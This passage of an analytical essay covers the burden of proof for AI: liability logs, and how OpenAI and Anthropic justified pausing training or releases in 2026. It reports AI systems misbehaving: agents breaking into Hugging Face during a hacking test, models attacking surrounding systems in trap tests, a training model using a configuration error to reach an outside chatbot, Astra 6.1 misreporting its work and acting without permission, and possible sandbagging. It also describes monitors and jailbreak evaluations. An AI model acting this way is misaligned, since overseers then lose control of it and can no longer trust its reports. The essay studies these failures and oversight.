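The proposal needs limits. A log may disappear because a disk failed, and a small gap unrelated to the dispute shouldn't decide it. Complete logs of prompts and messages also contain much private information about users and the people they write to. A court could reasonably shift the burden only where the missing part would probably have settled the disputed point, and lawmakers could specify how long companies must keep records of that kind.

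The rule could also count against the people it is meant to help. Some agents are software that anyone can download and run on their own computer. The user then controls the logging and could bear the burden of proof because of a setting she never saw. It would be fairer to place the burden on whoever chose the default setting, unless the user deliberately turned the log off.

California's AB 316 prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The injured person must still prove the rest of the claim, and will usually need the system's log to do so.

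## AI laboratories: what must be shown before a model is trained further or released

No American agency has to approve an AI model before a laboratory trains or releases it. The laboratory only has to satisfy itself that the model is safe enough, so it has the burden of proof and also decides whether it has met that burden. OpenAI is a well-documented example because it stopped work several times in 2026 and published its reasons.

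OpenAI's policy for these decisions, the *Preparedness Framework*, covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to such harm, so it needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model with Critical capability could open new routes, so it also needs those safeguards during development.

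### How "cannot rule out" reverses the default

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it was still developing. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system given only a broad goal.

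OpenAI had not yet shown that Astra could do either. Under the ordinary rule, anyone who wanted to restrict the model would first have had to show that it could. OpenAI instead paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, and continued testing.

In practice, OpenAI applied "cannot rule out" after strong results in coding and hacking tests, together with experts' assessments. Taken literally, the phrase would restrict every new model, since nobody can be certain that a model lacks an ability. The test results worked like the first set of facts in the Burdine case, which raised a presumption that the employer had to answer. For the lower threshold, OpenAI had already stopped waiting for such results. By December 2025 it was assuming that new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025).

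The restriction could be lifted if the developer shows either that the model lacks the dangerous ability or that the safeguards are good enough even if the model has it.

It is hard to show that an ability is missing. One working attack proves that a model can attack, but a failed test may mean only that the testers used poor prompts or that the model deliberately underperformed. Suppose testers think a model is equally likely to have the ability or not, and their test would reveal it 70% of the time. After a test that finds nothing, the probability that the model has the ability is still

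(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.23.

Three independent tests that found nothing would reduce it to about 2.6%. Running the same test three times would help much less, because whatever hid the ability the first time would probably hide it again.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks that use known flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better on it than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and also used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, its first model at that level, so the case for releasing it then depended on the safeguards.

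### The evidence for releasing Astra

OpenAI had to deal with two dangers: criminals might use Astra for attacks, and Astra might attack something on its own.

To stop criminals from misusing Astra, OpenAI trained it to refuse forbidden requests. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into giving forbidden help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If a criminal had ten unrelated tricks, each with an 8.5% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. Refusals alone would therefore be a weak safeguard. OpenAI also added software that looks for abuse, applied stricter rules to risky accounts, and at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

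The second danger had already happened. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while taking a hacking test. OpenAI turned the hardest tasks from that test into traps, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did, which is a large improvement. But if OpenAI ran 200 of these tests, Astra's true rate of attempted attacks could still be as high as 1.5% by the rule of three, and a model may behave well only when it recognises a trap.

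OpenAI also knew that its tests could miss new kinds of failure. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed in internal use in ways OpenAI's existing tests hadn't captured. OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before letting some staff use the model again.

### Stops between July and September

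| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped | What it wanted before continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July (announced) | Internal use of the model for long tasks | New tests and monitoring |
| 7 August | Work on Astra outside the stricter controls | Isolation, restricted network access and monitoring |
| 18 August (announced) | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned run for longer | More secure systems and more evidence of alignment |
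| 20 September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A secure way to train them without internet access |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training of the same base model |

The August pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading program rewards success. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it wanted more evidence of alignment, meaning that the model behaves as intended and accepts human oversight. It planned to get this evidence from smaller training runs before starting the largest one, which began on 28 August.

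Three weeks later, a model in training used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. Training resumed on 1 October with the models offline, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra for a different reason. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also continued tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, calling the standard for release "an extremely high bar".

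This decision is evidence that OpenAI's reviewers can refuse a valuable product. Comparing a model with the previous one is also easier than testing whether it is safe in absolute terms. Most medical devices reach the American market through a similar comparison with a device already on sale. But if each model only has to match the last, a weakness in the first can persist in all of them. A strict standard for release also wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because that attack began in a test inside OpenAI.

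### Safety cases for training runs

On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed moving the burden of proof to an earlier stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run. Ideally, these would be full safety cases like those for driverless cars. OpenAI calls that ideal an "aspirational north star" because AI is difficult to assess as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear power.

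The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several kinds of protection and evidence in the guidelines. The developer would measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and block the run if that rate exceeded a set level. It would hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to disguise bad intentions. It would also attack its own sandboxes and keep records that nobody can alter. However, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model.

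Under OpenAI's proposal, several senior leaders would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The leaders in charge of the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives the people who want to train the model a reason to find its faults early. The extra vetoes help only if the reviewers judge independently, as when two people check a face match.

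OpenAI applies the same default to individual alerts. Under the August rules, staff have 30 minutes to show that a top-priority alert is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The September guidelines would pause the run automatically if nobody acknowledged the alert in time. The Insider reports that OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room. The software that runs a model must get permission from Control Room before each answer, so no model can answer if Control Room fails. Any task in which the model acts as an agent also needs an approved safety justification.

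In August, OpenAI estimated that this kind of monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that by 18 November models had to pass a safety review at each of three stages (research, internal use and release). On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed extending the principle to every laboratory. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued that developers should have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

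They would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. At 1/4, its perplexity is 4. The measure is easy to calculate and hard to dispute within one company, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' figures are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more dangerous without crossing a threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own figures.

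### Anthropic's dropped pledge and its six-week delay

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction in February, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company wanted to avoid slowing development and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a rule, two companies missing the same evidence could reach different decisions if only one of them had a significant lead.

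OpenAI has a similar exception. AiNews quotes a clause that lets OpenAI, after rigorous confirmation, adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

In November, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no particular incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress was too slow. He still opposes stopping altogether, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

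Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can tell when the safety work is good enough. Before listing its shares in November, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors. The post accepts that the company did delay something, since a false statement to investors could have had legal consequences. But outsiders still don't know what evidence would end the delay.

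### When the developer judges its own evidence

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. All of them see more than an outsider would. But the leaders who decide are also harmed by a delay, and OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". An approver in that position may accept weak evidence without intending to.

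Employees can correct this if they are free to report bad results. Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the company accused them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures. They replied that they had acted within their duties and that the dismissals would frighten their colleagues. OpenAI denies dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The public evidence can't settle who is right. Even if OpenAI is right, its remaining staff may now be more cautious about what they tell outside reviewers.

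### Outside evaluators and auditors

A pilot last summer showed how little an outside reviewer may be able to publish. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher from each of two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, examined OpenAI's monitoring. They saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. Only a broad summary of the 61-page report they gave OpenAI was made public. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

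In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their tasks, as described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, are quite different, and so are the limits on them:

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to freely |
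| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish findings |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that assessors can't be independent if the company they assess controls so much of their access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read the internal company messages that employees can. OpenAI replied in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards exist yet for such work,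 that it expects to give assessors deeper access, and that they can ask to meet other staff.

Apollo's terms are better than the pilot's in one respect. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if it confirms the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal, and readers can draw their own conclusion from it, somewhat as a court can when a party withholds a record.

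An assessor can report a bad result, but OpenAI still decides whether to continue. The wider checks differ in their legal force:

- OpenAI presents the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House accord of September, which provides for an external auditor. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.
- Illinois's audit law is binding. A laboratory it covers has to comply whether or not it has signed anything.
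- OpenAI's framework for severe risks is its own policy, and OpenAI (2026) describes some of its internal practices as going beyond current law. It could presumably change those.

California sued OpenAI in November over what its Attorney General, Rob Bonta, described as 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In such a suit, the state ordinarily has to prove its case, and it does so after the incidents have happened.

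Amodei has proposed a federal law that would give someone outside the company the power to stop a model. It would require risk assessments before training as well as before release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models, and the law would block training or deployment if a model's safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

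### The argument over precaution

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that a developer should at least be able to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It makes sense to put this burden on the developer because it chooses to create the risk, profits from it and holds most of the evidence, while most of the people it could harm never agreed to the risk. The threshold formula also requires strong evidence when a wrong release would do far more harm than a delay. For example, if a wrong release would cost $200 billion and delaying a safe model for two months would cost $2 billion, release is justified only when the probability that the model is safe is at least 200/202, or about 99%.

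One objection is that nobody can prove a model safe, but a burden of proof rarely requires certainty. Researchers at Anthropic think that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible, but that a developer can still offer a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. That limit may be very hard to calculate for a kind of disaster that has never happened. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls for rethinking the foundations of AI laboratories' safety cases. If developers can't yet make such a case well, a rule that strictly required one would stop nearly all new models.

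Delay also harms people. Security staff could use Astra to find and fix flaws before criminals exploit them, and OpenAI expected its safeguards to obstruct some of that work at launch. Defenders of precaution can reply that thousands of deaths are irreversible, while a company can recover from a few weeks' delay. That reply is convincing only if the delay can end, and an approver who never specifies what evidence would be enough has in effect banned the model.

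The hardest objection to answer is that rivals may not wait. President Trump has resisted a slowdown because he thinks China would benefit. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (2026), published by the conservative site RedState, adds that Washington can't write Beijing's rules. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also opposes a slowdown, and Google released four of its Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

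The formula can include this objection. Let *r* be the chance that a rival will release an equally dangerous model anyway and cause the same harm. Waiting then prevents only a fraction 1 − *r* of the expected loss, so the threshold becomes

*p* > *H*(1 − *r*) / (*H*(1 − *r*) + *B*).

With *H* = 200, *B* = 2 and *r* = 0.9, the threshold falls from 99% to about 91%. A company that is sure its rivals will go ahead would need almost no evidence of safety. But the calculation assumes that a second dangerous model adds no harm and that the first release doesn't encourage the others. If two companies each release a model because the other probably will, both predictions come true, although neither has shown its model is safe.

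A company with a lead can accept some delay. Amodei says American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. American laboratories are often only a few months apart, which is why Amodei and OpenAI both want common rules. Zvi, the blogger who described Apollo's terms, supports slowing down but calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

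Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that common rules would create a new danger. He says that Amodei would give officials the power to shut down AI without explaining who would control the officials, and that large laboratories with many lawyers would write the rules. Published standards and a right of appeal would limit the officials' discretion, but a small laboratory would still find it harder than a large one to pay for the evidence.
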